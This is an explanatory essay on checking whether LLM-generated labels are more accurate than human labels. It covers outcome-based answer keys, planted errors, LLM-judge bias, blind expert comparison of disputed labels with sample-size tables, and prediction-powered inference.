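A senator's party doesn't depend on how anyone reads the message, so an answer key based on party can't contain a reader's bias. In the first version of the study, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), GPT-4, the experts and the crowd all guessed "Democrat" too often, the crowd most of all. An answer key written by any of them would have counted some of these mistakes as correct.

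The selection of crowd workers, if anything, favored the humans. In the first version, Törnberg rejected work that was no more accurate than guessing, so the criterion for judging accuracy also helped select the workers. A pilot test without strict quality controls had found crowd accuracy no better than chance.

However, GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, because the public text it was trained on could have included some of these messages with their authors' names. A recorded outcome is no longer an independent check if one labeler has already seen it. Developers can reduce this risk by using outcomes from after the model was trained.

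The outcome may also differ from what the labels are meant to measure. One message praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written it, but the author was a Republican. Their guesses were wrong if the labels are meant to identify the author's party. But if the labels are meant to identify the political view that the message expresses, the author's party is a poor criterion, because a Democrat could have written the same words. App downloads and store profits have the same weakness.

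Some questions have answers that a program can check. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine LLMs on decisions about cancer treatment and scored them with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. The scorer gives the same results each time it runs on the same answers, and it can't be biased toward its own writing because it produces none. But it can also repeat the same error every time, as the coding mistakes in MedCalc-Bench showed. People also choose the rules, and their choice may match one labeler's convention.

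**Planted errors.** A developer can take an accurate summary, change "rose" to "fell", and ask both labelers whether the summary still matches its source. The correct label follows from the change, so nobody has to judge it. The test also needs unchanged summaries, because a labeler that rejects everything would find every planted error. Törnberg used a very easy version to screen crowd workers, with messages such as "If one thing is certain, I am a Democrat!" Items this easy show whether a labeler is paying attention, but not how well it handles difficult cases. If an LLM plants the errors, they may be the kind that M detects most easily.

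**A judge from another model family.** Using another company's LLM costs little, but its mistakes may still favor M. In Hossain and colleagues' study, three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56. Two LLMs that judge only an essay can misjudge its writer in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that the crowd's ratings are inaccurate. Hasan and colleagues took the very similar empathy ratings from Llama and GPT-4o as further evidence of that inaccuracy.

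Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* argues that a judge and a system aren't independent if they share a model family, prompts or training signals, so choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough. A judge that was independent last year may not be independent now, because developers build popular judges into their systems. Dietz therefore wants fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle, and argues that developers can't build human judgment into a system in the same way. That is true of a live assessor, but a model trained on an assessor's past labels can still learn that assessor's habits.

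*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts list the information a good answer must contain and that an LLM only check whether each item is there. This leaves less room for the LLM's own standard of quality to affect the judgment, but that protection disappears if an LLM also writes the list.

A judge can favor one model without being related to either. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items. The model trained on human labels is right on those 80 and five more, and the model trained on machine labels is right on those 80 and ten more. The judge counts the extra correct answers as errors, so it gives the weaker model 95 points and the stronger one 90. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge always reverses the ranking when every model it evaluates is right wherever the judge is right.

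Developers can test whether an LLM judge favors one source, but a small test provides almost no evidence. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used an LLM to grade diagnoses from people and from MIRA, a medical AI agent. A physician who didn't know the sources agreed with the LLM on 96.5% of 200 cases. For 37 patients who each had one diagnosis from a person and one from MIRA, the LLM showed no sign of favoring either source. But if it disagreed with the physician on 3.5% of those 74 diagnoses, there were only two or three disagreements to analyze. The statistical test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. The paper cautions that the test had little power.

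### A blind comparison of disputed labels

When no outcome or computed answer exists, experts can compare the two labelers directly:

1. Have H and M label the same items, and record the share on which they disagree, *d*.
2. Draw a random sample of the disagreements.
3. Show experts each item with its two labels in random order, without saying which label is whose.
4. Count the share of the sample that M wins, *p*.

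For yes-or-no labels, M gains on H wherever M is right and loses wherever H is right, so:

- M's lead in accuracy = *dp* − *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*(2*p* − 1)

If they disagree on 15% of items and M wins 60% of those, M's lead is 3 percentage points. With 200 disagreements in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 5 points.

The experts can skip the 85% of items on which H and M agree, because a shared answer can't change the lead. They would have to review about 1,330 randomly sampled items to find 200 disagreements.

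As with medical tests, the comparison doesn't show how accurate each labeler is. If 95% of the shared answers are right, M is 89.75% accurate and H is 86.75% accurate. If only 80% of the shared answers are right, M is 77% accurate and H is 74% accurate. A developer might accept the labels in the first case and reject them in the second.

The number of disagreements that experts must judge depends mostly on how evenly the two labelers split them. The table shows how many give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

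| Share M really wins | M's lead if *d* is 15% | Umpire always right | Umpire wrong at random 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.5 points | about 780 | about 2,180 |
| 60% | 3 points | about 195 | about 540 |
| 70% | 6 points | about 47 | about 134 |

Adding items to the check reduces random error but not bias. The umpire from the first example favors H, so 2,000 of its judgments would only make a developer more confident in the wrong winner.

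The sample also has to be random. Hasan and colleagues chose the essays with the largest disagreements for their blind comparison, so the LLM's 18 wins out of 20 don't justify putting 90% into the formula.

### How blind comparisons go wrong

Many evaluations don't report whether they were blind. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people assessed LLMs. Only 41 reported that the assessors didn't know the source, 20 reported that they did, and most of the rest gave no information.

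Hiding each rating's source may not be enough if experts also read the reasons for it, since a fluent explanation can persuade them or reveal who wrote it. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert read the justifications from a human reviewer and from GPT-5-mini for 85 of 1,007 ratings, where the two differed in direction. The expert chose the human's rating 40 times, GPT-5-mini's 26 times and something in between 19 times. The human's lead is (40 − 26)/1,007, or 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3 points. Even if the expert was unbiased, the result is too uncertain to show which was better.

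When labels have more than two options, the labelers can disagree and both be wrong, so the experts need a "neither" option. The lead is then the share of all items that M wins minus the share that H wins.

In some checks, the LLMs being tested help decide the correct labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people review disputed labels in datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are statements an LLM has made up. Both reviewers saw the original label and the reasons given by two LLMs. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote of the original label, the two LLMs and the two reviewers decided it. For a yes-or-no label, the reviewers' votes canceled out, so the LLMs decided the label whenever they agreed with each other.

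An LLM can also influence the result by affecting which human verdicts are reviewed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6, on JudgeBench, a benchmark for such judges. On their 69 disagreements, the final human verdict favored GPT-6 57 times and JEV once. A human annotator first decided each case without LLM assistance. Another LLM then judged the case, and if it disagreed with the annotator, a second person made the final decision. If this LLM shared GPT-6's errors, human verdicts for JEV were more likely to be reviewed. But this bias would have to account for at least 28 of GPT-6's 57 wins to bring the two judges level, which seems unlikely.

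Experts may also lack a clear rule. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two people independently labeled articles for practices such as data sharing, and an expert settled their disagreements. About a third of the audited data-sharing labels needed correction because of disagreement about the definition, not oversight. If experts judge labels without a written definition, they may only be choosing the labels of whoever shares their convention.

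*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that avoided most of these problems. Two people labeled German radiology reports on cancer patients, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements to produce the answer key. Two senior oncologists then reviewed the cases where an open model, gpt-oss:120b, disagreed with the key on 300 test reports. They didn't know which answer came from which source. They upheld the key in 50 of the 64 disagreements about how the cancer had responded to treatment. The model was right in at most the other 14, so the key was more accurate by at least 36 reports, or about 12 percentage points.

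But the key combined the work of two coders and an oncologist, while the study compared the model with the average coder. Against the original key, the coders' accuracy was 86.0% and the model's was 78.3%. Passweg and colleagues point out that the key favored the coders, because a mistake both coders made became the correct answer. Against the revised key, the model met their standard of being at most five points less accurate than the coders. So the same labels support different conclusions depending on whether H is one person or a careful team.

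### Testing the trained models

More accurate labels don't always train the better model, so developers who care about the trained models should also run the blind comparison on the models' answers to new items.

Comparing the trained models may take no more expert work than comparing the labels. Suppose the two models disagree on only 5% of new items, and the model trained on machine labels wins 60% of a sample of 200 disagreements. Its lead is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.7. The interval is narrower than for the labels because the models disagree less often, but developers need more unlabeled items to find 200 disagreements.

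### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small trusted one

If experts can judge only 200 disagreements and an LLM can judge thousands, developers can combine the two. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It uses the small sample to measure the LLM's bias and then subtracts that bias from the LLM's result on the large sample:

- corrected result = LLM's result on the large sample + (experts' result − LLM's result) on the small sample

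Suppose an LLM judge decides 3,000 disagreements and gives M 70% of them. On another 200 drawn at random from the same set, the LLM gives M 71% and experts give it 58%. The LLM seems to favor M by 13 points, so M's corrected share of the 3,000 is 57%. If H and M disagree on 15% of items, M's estimated lead over H falls from 6 points to 2.1.

*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of correction gives valid confidence intervals however bad the automatic predictions are. The basic version requires both samples to be drawn at random from the same population, so 200 especially difficult cases would not qualify. The method also treats the experts' answers as correct, so if the experts lean toward H, the corrected result will too.

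The number of labels saved varies by task. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. They needed 21 trusted labels instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest, and 764 instead of 900 for a question about gene activity. When they treated the predictions as correct, their confidence intervals missed the true value in every test.

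Dorner and colleagues worked out how much the method can save. Write *r* for the correlation between the automatic and trusted verdicts on the same items. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, *n* trusted ones are worth at most:

- *n*/(1 − *r*²) trusted verdicts

Assume the LLM judge is equally accurate whichever labeler is right. If M is right in 60% of the disagreements and the judge is correct 75% of the time, adding its verdicts to 200 expert verdicts gives at most the precision of about 264 expert verdicts alone. If the judge is correct 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 540. Judges that accurate may be rare on disputed items, which are often the ones that are difficult for LLMs.

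The limit is stricter when developers want to measure a trained model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, *r*² can't exceed one half, so the automatic verdicts can at best double the value of the expert ones. High agreement with experts doesn't remove this limit. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with experts 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't show which answers are wrong.

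The best possible saving was usually below this limit in tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

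Developers can use fewer expert labels when judging an answer is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to three quarters. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for planning studies that combine expert labels with model predictions.

The limit also applies to people. If the majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the trained model, their votes can at best double the value of the expert labels, no matter how many are collected.
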